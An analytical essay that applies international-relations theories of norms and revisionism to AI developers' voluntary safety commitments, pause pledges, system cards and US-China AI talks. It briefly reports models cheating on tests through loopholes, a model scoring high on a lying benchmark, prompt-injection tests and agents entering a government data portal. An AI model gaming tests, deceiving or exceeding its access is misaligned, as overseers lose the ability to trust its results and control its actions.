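Where no law applies, a developer that breaks a shared safety norm mostly has to worry about how customers, staff and rivals will react, and how much depends on the strength of the norm. Research in international politics on how norms between states grow, weaken and disappear suggests ways to judge how strong the norms between AI developers are.

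### How norms grow and die

Finnemore and Sikkink, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), describe the life cycle of a norm in three stages. A norm emerges when campaigners persuade a few governments to adopt it, as Henry Dunant did in the 1860s for the protection of wounded soldiers. If enough governments join, others adopt the norm to protect their reputation, even if nobody at home is asking for it. Finnemore and Sikkink call this second stage a cascade, and found that it rarely begins before about a third of all states have joined. The last stage is internalisation, when people no longer think of the norm as a choice, as with women's right to vote in most countries.

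Safety frameworks emerged quickly. METR introduced the idea in 2023, Anthropic published the first one that September, and by May 2024 sixteen companies had promised to publish their own. The one-third figure means little for such a small group, but Finnemore and Sikkink also point out that some members matter more than others because the norm can't achieve its purpose without them, and this applies to companies as well. A landmine ban does little good if the main producers stay out, and the same is true of safety tests if the developer of the most capable model skips them.

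Scholars call open dispute over a norm "contestation." Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2018) argue in *Things We Lost in the Fire* that its effect depends on what the dispute is about. In a dispute over application, both sides accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case. Disputes over validity, in which one side rejects the norm itself, often weaken it.

Japan first disputed how the ban on commercial whaling applied, and later disputed whether the ban was valid at all. After the International Whaling Commission adopted the ban in the 1980s, Japan went on killing whales under an exception for scientific research. In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled that Japan's Antarctic programme did not qualify. Japan left the commission in 2019 and openly resumed commercial whaling.

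Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, found that norms stay robust through disputes over how to apply them, as long as those disputes don't become permanent. In their contemporary cases, challengers turned against the norm itself when they thought international institutions had treated them unfairly. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered more.

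The political scientists Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in 2012 that a norm disappears when some actors violate it, nobody punishes them and others follow. Sometimes a rival norm takes its place. One norm that decayed this way was the rule that submarines must bring a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship. Germany accepted the rule in 1936 and abandoned it soon after the Second World War began, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. The Nuremberg judges did not base Admiral Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the rule, partly because the British and Americans had done much the same.

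### Reading a breach

The violator's explanation and other people's reactions are better evidence of a norm's strength than the breach itself. People also break laws that almost everyone supports, so a breach doesn't prove that a norm is weak.

A violator that hides its breach expects to lose something if others find out, so the norm still has some force. A violator that makes an excuse accepts the rule but claims that this case is an exception. In its 1986 ruling on American support for rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule when it defends its conduct by appealing to an exception, whether or not the exception applies. A violator that says the rule is wrong or no longer binds anyone is attacking the norm.

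When a developer breaks a shared safety norm, objections from rivals are better evidence of the norm's strength than objections from campaigners, because the norm consists of what developers expect of each other. But a developer that calls a competitor reckless may be trying to win that competitor's customers. Silence is also hard to interpret, since rivals may not have noticed the breach or may be planning to do the same.

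Companies can also rewrite their own rules, an option that states bound by a treaty lack. A change that removes the core of a promise has much the same effect as disputing the norm's validity, even if the company never criticises the norm.

### What companies could show for their promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments by July 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest.

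OpenAI scored 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Microsoft 73. Amazon and Meta both scored 67. The average was 53 percent. Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, at 13 percent.

Early signatories did better. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 percent. This fits the idea of a cascade, in which latecomers join partly for their reputation. The gap may also arise because some of the later signatories build few models of their own. Wang and colleagues point out that promises such as protecting model weights hardly apply to them.

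The average score also varied greatly between commitments. Watermarking came first with 92 percent, but many companies earned those points automatically because they had no models that produced sound or images. Public reporting averaged 64 percent, red-teaming 35 and rewards for outsiders who report faults 34. The security of model weights came last, with 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 23 percent in its results. The figures differ because Palantir gets no points for this commitment in the first and full marks in the second.

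The individual indicators are more informative about the shared safety norms.

| Indicator | Companies with published evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Reports what its model can do | 16 |
| Has outsiders red-team its models | 8 |
| Red-teams its models itself | 7 |
| Reports the results of safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-teams for every risk named in the commitments | 2 |
| Shares non-public information with government | 2 |

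All sixteen companies described their models' abilities, which also helps advertise them. Only five published safety evaluation results, which buyers are less likely to ask for and which may embarrass the company.

A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate published evidence, so a company may have done the work without reporting it. Only one of the eight commitments, public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Cohere and Stability AI, for instance, got credit for external red-teaming but not for internal red-teaming, though a company that hires outsiders to attack its model has probably tried attacking it too.

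### Grades for nine companies

Seven outside experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from AI, gave the experts material on 37 indicators in six areas. Each expert graded only some areas and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The overall score is the average across the six areas, on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). The table shows that score and the grades for four of the areas.

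| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 0.88 | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D |
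| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety covers plans for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. No company had a plan that satisfied the reviewers, and the three leaders scored higher mainly because of their research.

Of the eight companies the institute had also graded in winter 2025, four received a lower overall grade this time and only Meta received a higher one. These lower grades are only weak evidence that the companies became less careful, because the institute had added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military use.

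Some of the indicators also reflect the institute's own views. A company can earn credit for endorsing a 2025 statement the institute organised, which calls for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. It can also earn credit for answering the institute's questionnaire. Five companies answered it, the same number as in the previous edition according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025). xAI had answered before but did not this time.

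### Disclosure is easier to grade than conduct

Every company in the Future of Life Institute's index got at least as high a grade for sharing information as for assessing risk. Publishing a document is easier than running a demanding test, and graders can check the document remotely. The institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies say about themselves, and that it often can't tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little about them.

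Reviewers noticed differences between policy and conduct where they had other evidence. Meta's written policy on whistleblowers scored reasonably well, but the company had enforced an agreement that barred a former employee from criticising Meta. The index includes some evidence of conduct, such as lawsuits, safety incidents and public benchmark results. But a score based mostly on documents may favour companies that write well over those that do good work but publish little.

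Testing the models directly avoids some of these problems. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports on a set of tests that the start-up Gray Swan launched in December 2026. One measures how often a model cheats by exploiting a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1 percent, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

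Google's larger Gemini 4 models did best on a different test, in which attackers hid malicious instructions in the material a model was reading. One company can therefore rank near the top on one test and near the bottom on another, which an average grade would not show. However, Gray Swan's results are little evidence of whether developers comply with the norms, because a developer could run every test it had promised and still release a model that cheats, or skip them all and happen to release one that doesn't.

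### Publishing a framework

Publishing a safety framework is the strongest of the shared norms. Twenty companies have signed the Seoul commitments, including four that joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve that have published a framework. Six have not: 01.AI, Inflection, Minimax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on its devices.

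The number of frameworks has grown since an earlier version of METR's list, which had eleven, including a draft from xAI but none from Nvidia. Ten of the original sixteen signatories have published one. They include all the American companies that were competing to build the strongest model, and the norm depends most on these companies.

xAI's conduct shows some of the norm's force. The Seoul deadline was February 2025, and xAI met it with a draft that Gallagher describes as largely placeholders. The fuller version came six months late. A company that didn't care about the norm would have had no reason to publish placeholders on time.

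California law now supports this norm by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework. But METR had counted all twelve frameworks by December 2025, before the law took effect, so legal duty can't explain most of them. Companies may still have published them hoping to avoid or shape stricter laws.

The companies agree less about what belongs in a framework. All twelve frameworks describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, but only nine state when the company will run its tests. Seven state that it will try to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. Without this, a test can miss a danger that users later find.

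The texts also change often. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to May 2025 and five more since February 2026. Frequent revision may mean a company is learning from experience, but it also makes breaches harder to identify, because a critic first has to find out which version was in force when the company released the model.

### System cards that come late

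In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of the world's strongest models, without a model card, Google's name for a system card. The company said the release was experimental, and published a card about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model at the frontier.

The White House commitments of July 2023 partly supported OpenAI's excuse, because they covered only models more powerful than any already released. Google's excuse was weaker, because calling a release experimental doesn't make a powerful model less dangerous to the people who can already use it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises.

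xAI's release of Grok 4 in July 2025 drew objections from people who worked for its rivals. Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic, both safety researchers, publicly criticised the company for publishing no system card. Marks called this reckless and out of line with the practice of other major developers, though he admitted that they had faults too. An adviser to xAI replied that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a card in August.

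None of these companies argued that developers need not publish system cards. Google and xAI both eventually published one, xAI after criticism from competitors' employees who were speaking for themselves. The norm that a leading model should have a system card therefore looks fairly strong, but the companies disagree about the deadline and about which models count as leading.

### Models that fall outside the rule

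Some harder cases involve the rules in a company's own framework. Gallagher describes three from the records of the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and violations of those policies. The account comes from a critic, but it includes the companies' replies.

The clearest case is xAI's coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. xAI had published a limit of 50 percent on the MASK test, which measures lying. Only a week later it released the model, which scored 71.9 percent. Gallagher doubts the company's excuse that coding models were exempt, because coding models increasingly act on their own, and a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it does.

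xAI did not hide the score or reject its own rule, so this was a dispute over application. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 percent, just under the limit. Perhaps xAI had worked to make the model more honest, or perhaps it had worked on the test result. Either way, the company seems to have thought that the limit mattered for a general-purpose model. The Future of Life Institute is less generous. Its reviewers called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding", because no procedure connects a breach to the decision to release.

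OpenAI's case depended on what one sentence meant. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model OpenAI rated High in cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that, under OpenAI's framework, this rating required safeguards against misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals the developer did not intend. OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

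OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for a model that could also work independently over long periods. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found no ambiguity. OpenAI's reading would also make the safeguards depend on a kind of independence that the company said it had no robust way to measure.

Google's case concerned an update to Deep Think, a Gemini 3 mode for difficult reasoning. The new version, also released in February 2026, scored 84.6 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, compared with 31.1 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google promises in its framework to run new safety evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance".

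A Google spokesperson first told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the older evaluations applied. When asked again, the spokesperson said Google had run additional evaluations and found the model safe. Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. The timing makes that plausible but doesn't prove it. Outsiders can't check the additional evaluations because Google did not publish them with the update.

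In all three cases the company defended itself by appealing to the norm, as a state does when it claims an exception. On Deitelhoff and Zimmermann's theory, a single dispute over how a norm applies does little harm. But these three happened within about six months, at three different companies, and no outside body could settle any of them. If companies keep concluding that the rule doesn't cover an inconvenient model, the dispute becomes permanent, and the norm may weaken even though nobody has rejected it. A developer could prevent this by writing each exception into its framework before the next release, while critics can still argue against it.

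### Outside access before release

Developers broadly accept that outsiders should test their models, but they have not agreed on when, for how long or on whose terms. In November 2023, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*, eight of the later Seoul signatories agreed to give deeper access to their models before release. Politico reported the following April that most of the leading developers had not yet given the British government's AI Safety Institute that access. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, objected to companies having to take separate tests in every country. He didn't deny that a government should test the models, so his objection was to how the norm would be applied.

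Practice caught up somewhat later that year, when Anthropic and OpenAI both let the British institute test models before release. Wang and colleagues credited only these two companies with sharing non-public information with the American government, because both had signed agreements giving its safety institute access.

Two years later, the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all worked with outside testers, but almost no company had an independent review of its own safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered to pay their testers, which may make a tester reluctant to upset its client. OpenAI also disclosed that some outside testing finished only after many of its staff had been using the model. The institute gave OpenAI credit for this disclosure, since no other company explained how outside tests related to internal use.

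Governments sometimes get access to models by asking for it. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners in the summer of 2026 because the American government wanted time to assess its capabilities. OpenAI's compliance is weak evidence of how strong the norm between developers is, because few companies would refuse such a request from their own government.

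Outside access is therefore a contested norm. Developers that grant it can point to a real practice. But there is no agreed standard for how much access is enough, and testing counts as outside testing whether the tester has four weeks or four days, so developers that delay or restrict access have an excuse.

### Stopping when a model is too dangerous

The promise to stop developing or deploying a model is the weakest of the shared norms. In December 2025, METR found that nine of the twelve published frameworks stated conditions for halting deployment, and eight stated conditions for halting development. The frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta stated both. By July 2026, the Future of Life Institute had concluded that all four companies had weakened or cancelled their pledges to pause unilaterally.

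The two findings are compatible, because METR checked whether a framework contained such a condition, while the institute's reviewers judged how much it still required. The other four companies with conditions for halting development were Magic, G42, Microsoft and Nvidia. They compete less directly to build the most capable model, so they give up less by promising to halt.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement. One reviewer said Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The order of events only partly supports this, because OpenAI adopted its clause about rivals' conduct in April 2025, ten months before Anthropic dropped its pledge. Anthropic's retreat therefore can't have set the example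 for that change.

Panke and Petersohn's account fits better. Several companies loosened the same promise within about two years, and none faced serious consequences. Most of the objections came from reviewers and watchdogs. Rivals had little reason to complain because they had loosened the promise too.

The companies made these changes by rewriting the rule, and did not call them breaches. Anthropic argued openly that a company should not have to stop while others carry on. The dispute over the rule's validity is limited to the duty to stop alone, since the companies say they would accept a duty to stop together. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development, and the head of Google DeepMind has said he would support a pause.

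A norm of joint stopping could therefore replace the old one, but so far it is only a proposal. It would require several well-funded companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that each could verify. No company has promised to go first or said what would trigger a pause, what would end it, or who would decide.

Companies can also pause without having promised to. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of both companies pointed to their own recent pauses in testing and releasing models that fell short of their safety standards. Their conduct may have been better than their written promises. But a rival deciding whether to hold back cannot count on the other company to pause again, because that company is free to refuse.

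## What it means to be satisfied or revisionist

A company that could refuse a pause may still agree to one, depending largely on whether it wants to keep its place in the market, take a rival's place, or get rid of the rules altogether. Scholars of international politics have tried since the 1950s to sort states by such aims. Their categories apply fairly well to AI developers, but some of the scholars' early mistakes are easy to repeat.

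### The dissatisfied challenger

Between the two world wars, "revisionist" countries were those that opposed the Treaty of Versailles, according to an article in the Macau Daily Times. The political scientist A.F.K. Organski helped broaden the idea with power transition theory, which he set out in *World Politics* (1958). He pictured the world's states as a pyramid, with a dominant state at the top that has shaped the rules and gains most from them. Other states industrialise at different speeds, and occasionally one becomes nearly as strong as the dominant state. Organski thought a major war was most likely at that point, provided the challenger was also dissatisfied with the existing order.

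The United States overtook Britain around the end of the nineteenth century without a war. Organski thought this was because Americans were broadly content with the order the British had built. Germany also caught up with Britain, but fought it twice. According to *Tracing the modes of China's revisionism in the Indo-Pacific* (Natalizia and Termine, 2020), Organski and his later co-author Jacek Kugler argued that countries like Germany are dissatisfied because they usually reach full strength only after others have written the rules and shared out the benefits.

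The theory is easier to apply in hindsight than in advance. If the main evidence that Germany was dissatisfied is that it went to war, no one could have used its dissatisfaction to predict the war. Rising states also don't always challenge the existing order. According to an essay in Russia in Global Affairs, emerging powers ask for a greater voice and criticize domination by one state, but have done little in practice to resist it.

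In 1994 Randall Schweller also classified states by how much they would risk to get what they want. His "lions" accept heavy losses to keep what they have but only small ones to gain more, while "lambs" accept only small losses for either. "Jackals" want more but avoid risk, so they wait for a stronger aggressor and follow it, as Italy followed Germany into war in 1940. "Wolves" would risk their own survival to get what they want. Among AI developers, a jackal would never be the first to drop a safety test, but would gladly drop it once a rival had. To outsiders, it would look just like a developer that wanted to keep the test and dropped it only for fear of falling behind.

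### A checklist for China

Alastair Iain Johnston's *Is China a Status Quo Power?* (2003) replaced such labels with five questions:

- Does the state join the institutions that regulate its peers?
- Does it keep their rules once it has joined?
- Does it try to change those rules in ways that would defeat their purpose?
- Do its leaders want a radical redistribution of power?
- Does the state act to bring that about, especially by military means?

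Johnston found that China, nearly isolated in the 1960s, had since joined most of the organisations that comparable countries belonged to. It had also signed most of the arms control agreements open to it. Human rights and Taiwan were harder cases. He saw little sign that China was working hard to counter American power, and concluded that the evidence did not support calling China clearly revisionist.

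That judgment is more than twenty years old. Natalizia and Termine studied China's regional security policy from 1989 to 2019 and call China an "incremental" revisionist, meaning that it seeks gradual and selective change. They contrast it with Japan between 1926 and 1941, which challenged the regional order openly and by force.

Johnston's checklist has held up better than his verdict, and it also works for companies: an observer can ask whether a developer signed the commitments, kept them, or rewrote them until they no longer constrained it. But the checklist covers both rules (the first three questions) and power (the last two), and a state can do well on one set and badly on the other.

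### Rules and rank

Cooley, Nexon and Ward (2019), in *Revising order or challenging the balance of military power?*, ask separately whether a state accepts the existing rules and whether it accepts the balance of military power. They criticise accounts that place every state on one line, from supporting the status quo to wanting to overturn everything. A state that obeys every rule while building an army to surpass the leader's would fall somewhere in the middle of that line, and so would a state that is content with its strength but wants different rules, although the two want different things.

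| | Content with the distribution of power | Wants to change it |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the rules | Status-quo | Positionalist |
| Wants to change the rules | Reformist | Revolutionary |

A leading state can offer rule changes to a reformist state, which wants different rules, without giving up any of its own strength. The same offer would do little for a positionalist state, which wants more power. A revolutionary state wants to change both the rules and the distribution of power. Napoleonic France was revolutionary because it threatened both the principle of monarchy and the balance of power.

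A state's place in the table doesn't reveal its motives. In their later *Building a more robust framework on revisionism* (2023), Natalizia and Termine point out that a state may want change because it is greedy or because it feels unsafe. The table also doesn't show how the state will pursue its aims. Kai He and colleagues list four peaceful methods: reforming an institution, obstructing it, leaving it or competing with it. A developer that dislikes a safety norm could likewise lobby for a different test, sign the promise but publish nothing, withdraw from it, or set up a rival standards body.

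### Developers in the four cells

For AI, the rules in the table can be read as the shared safety norms, and the distribution of power as the ranking of developers by capability and market share.

Amazon is a plausible status-quo actor. It signed the White House and Seoul commitments and has published a safety framework. Its cloud business sells other companies' models as well as its own, so it earns money whichever developer leads. But it has reason to want a better position for its own models, so it doesn't fit the category perfectly.

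Anthropic looks more like a reformist. Reformists can want some rules to be stricter and others looser. Anthropic topped the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026, so it had little reason to want a different ranking. But it has called for embedded evaluators and legislation on the pace of development, and has dropped its own promise to pause alone.

Meta is closer to a positionalist. It is trying to catch up with the leaders and says it holds much the same norms, and its overall safety grade rose in 2026. In November its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity could lose control of superintelligence and urged researchers to leave the "default path", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If Meta began to push for new rules as well as a higher rank, it would no longer be a positionalist.

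No leading developer is clearly revolutionary. A revolutionary company would try to take the lead while releasing its strongest models untested, and would argue that safety tests exist only to protect the incumbents. DeepSeek has very low safety grades, but it has signed a set of safety commitments. xAI has missed deadlines and made exceptions for itself, but it hasn't said that developers should abandon the norms.

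If Meta overtook Anthropic, Anthropic would lose customers, but safety testing could continue. If a company that rejected the norms took the lead, the most capable model would be untested, and other developers would face pressure to cut their own tests. A leader that mistakes a positionalist for a revolutionary may start racing and destroy norms its rival was willing to keep. If it makes the opposite mistake, it may keep holding back while the rival pulls ahead.

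The two questions are harder to separate in AI when a norm affects how developers rank. A duty to test before release leaves a challenger free to catch up, but a rule that slows everyone equally keeps the leader in front. A company may oppose such a rule only because it is behind. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty raises the same difficulty because it recognises five nuclear-armed states and forbids other members from acquiring the weapons. India called this discriminatory and never signed.

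A leader could help to distinguish the two kinds of challenger by offering the terms in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing model, where the leader waits for its rival to draw level before both continue at the speed of safety. A challenger that objects only to being behind should accept, while one that objects to restraint would refuse. A challenger that wants first place, and not just equality, might also refuse, so the offer can't identify every positionalist.

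### Revisionist by whose rules?

In *Whose Revisionism, Which International Order?*, Kustermans, de Carvalho and Beaumont (2023) argue that conduct is revisionist only if it breaks the rules of a particular order. Few rules forbid a country to grow richer or stronger, so they doubt that wanting more power is revisionist in itself. They also object to Schweller's list of historical wolves, which runs from Alexander the Great to Hitler. Seizing land breaks the rules today but did not necessarily do so in medieval Europe.

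Their own typology classifies revisionists by whether an order accepts their ends and means as legitimate. "Competitive" revisionists pursue an accepted end by forbidden means. India's 1998 nuclear test is one of their examples, because India used a means many governments condemned to seek the status other powers already had. "Creative" revisionists use accepted means to promote a new end. From a Russian or Chinese point of view, Norway and Canada fit this category because they want states to judge each other partly by whether they are democratic. "Revolutionary" revisionists reject both the accepted ends and the accepted means.

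By this standard, Meta's wish to lead is not revisionist. Companies are supposed to compete, and antitrust law limits agreements not to. A developer that skipped promised tests to get ahead would be a competitive revisionist, whereas one that passed every test but wanted the industry to judge companies by their restraint would be a creative revisionist. Anthropic's supporters may see its campaign for pacing as ordinary reform, but its competitors may see it as an attempt to change the terms of competition to ones on which Anthropic expects to win.

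Kustermans and colleagues also describe "sovereign play", in which a player interprets the rules generously in its own favour without rejecting them. They count this as status-quo behaviour and note that powerful states often claim the privilege while denying it to others. OpenAI's and Google's interpretations of their own safety frameworks may be examples of sovereign play. A newcomer that interpreted its own promises as generously might get less sympathy.

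Whether a developer counts as satisfied or revisionist also depends on how much the shared norms require. Most leading developers accept norms that only require them to describe their models and report some tests. But if the norms also require a developer to stop when its model is too dangerous, even if its rivals continue, then several of the largest developers have become revisionist since 2025, despite having signed the Seoul commitments.

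Kustermans and colleagues answer that scholars can study who uses the label, against whom and on the basis of which rules, even if this makes it seem a matter of opinion. Such study helps a historian more than a developer that has to decide this month whether to release a model. The developer can ask whether its rival will run a particular test even if that means losing the lead. This narrower question doesn't depend on any agreement about what the whole order is.

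### When a developer gives its model away

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. Open-weight release is hard to classify because none of the five common safety practices forbids it. The White House commitments to protect weights covered only proprietary and unreleased ones, so companies remained free to publish others. Programmers have also shared code for decades, so a developer that publishes weights can claim to follow a norm older than those about AI safety. Publication also supports outside scrutiny, since anyone can test the model without permission.

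A company can't take back weights that others have copied, and users can train away the safeguards. Once weights are published, the Seoul promise to keep risks below a threshold therefore depends almost entirely on what the developer checked beforehand. A company that published dangerous weights without checking would undermine the promise far more than one that offered the same model on its own servers and could switch it off.

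A company that is behind can also use openness to gain position, attracting users by giving away what the leader sells. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI. That is positionalist conduct, and it doesn't break any safety norm if the developers have tested their models properly.

How a company prepares the release is therefore better evidence than the release itself. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. It concluded that even this version stayed below its High threshold. A developer that published an equally capable model without any such check would be ignoring the testing norm.

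The stakes also depend on how far open models trail the leading closed ones. While the gap is as wide as it was in October 2026, new dangers will usually appear in closed models first. If the gap closes, an untested open release could be the first to cross a threshold.

### Seventeen Chinese companies

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) compares these with the Seoul commitments of seven months earlier. Both call for red-teaming to find severe threats, openness about what models can and can't do, and internal structures to keep models secure. Some of the wording is identical, and Singer infers that the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text.

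The Chinese companies promised more on the security of data and critical infrastructure, and included a line on safety measures for open-source projects. But their text does not focus, as Seoul's does, on setting risk thresholds and saying what a company will do if a model crosses them. Singer suggests that the government wanted AI to boost the economy and did not want to appear to overregulate after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

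The Chinese promises also have more official backing. The think tank that announced them belongs to the industry ministry, which also guides the industry alliance behind them. The alliance's earlier recommendations and pledge, from 2019 and 2020, later formed the basis of regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The new commitments may therefore be closer to becoming law than a Western company's promise. They are also weaker evidence of what the companies themselves want, since a company may sign only because a ministry expects it to.

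On a favourable reading, Chinese developers accept most of the shared norms and arrived at them through their own institutions. Singer notes that China launched its own governance initiative two weeks before it signed the British-led Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, and regards the two as complementary. On a sceptical reading, the companies copied the promises that were easy to keep and left out the hard one. METR lists no published framework from any of the three Chinese companies that signed at Seoul or joined later, which gives the sceptical reading some support.

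But the sceptical reading also applies to American companies, because the leading ones have loosened their own promises to pause. The Seoul and Chinese texts differ most on pausing, and these companies have moved towards the Chinese position.

### Which government wants to change the rules?

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China called for all countries to have an equal right to develop AI, and it opposed technological monopolies. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation, which China offered to host in Shanghai.

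These proposals could be an attempt to build rules where few exist, which would hardly be revisionist because the existing order is unfinished. But they would also strengthen China's position, since an organisation in Shanghai would give Beijing influence over the agenda and equal access to technology would mean ending American restrictions on chips.

China thus wants both different rules and a larger share of AI capability, which puts it in the revolutionary cell of the table with Napoleon's France. But China signed the Bletchley Declaration and makes its case through summits and draft charters. The table shows what an actor wants to change, but not how much or how fast. Natalizia and Termine's term "incremental" describes China's conduct on AI better than "revolutionary" does.

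The leading state may also be revisionist. Van Jackson, a scholar of Asian security, argued on the blog Duck of Minerva that leading powers impose new orders and expect others to join. Power transition theory also allows for this, since a dominant state can strike at a rising one. Jackson cites work by Steve Chan, Weixing Hu and Kai He, who compared governments' policy statements, participation in institutions and votes at the United Nations. The United States looked revisionist in some respects by those measures, at least compared with China. A reader replied that the word is much less useful if every leading power is revisionist by nature.

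American AI policy gives some support to Jackson's argument. In 2023 the White House obtained voluntary commitments from the companies. In January 2025 President Trump revoked his predecessor's main order on AI safety, and the following month the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which China signed. That September an American official told the UN Security Council that his government rejected centralised global governance of AI. According to VOA, Trump said at the APEC summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

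This would make the United States a reformist in Cooley and colleagues' table, since it is happy to be ahead but wants different rules. Its defenders can reply that it rejected only international control. Britain also declined to sign in Paris, and few people would say it opposes AI safety. American companies continued to test their models, and six of them signed the White House accord in September 2026. The administration's objection to global regulation therefore doesn't show that it wants developers to give up their shared norms.

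### Talks between rivals

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026. On 24 September Trump said that he wanted AI left "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). The same day, The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi was urging safeguards. Roytburg reported that the two governments had already begun talking about AI.

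The United States and China announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The dialogue's next exchange is due in November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost the same, though the American one uses "Super Intelligence", Trump's preferred name for the technology, and the Chinese one uses "AI".

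Neither passage defines an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu, interviewed by AFP, asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer on each side. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into the other country's computer systems. OpenAI's agents had already entered an Australian government health data portal. If something similar happened to a Chinese system, Washington would need a quick way to persuade Beijing that it was not a deliberate attack.

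The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, said in more general terms that Xi had called for the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

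On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change from his position in September, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

The US and China kept competing for position throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, including chips they rent abroad. Bessent said American developers had to keep their lead and that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Two governments that disagree about who should lead can still agree on a few rules. Washington and Moscow, for example, set up their hotline in 1963, after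 the Cuban missile crisis, and remained rivals for decades.

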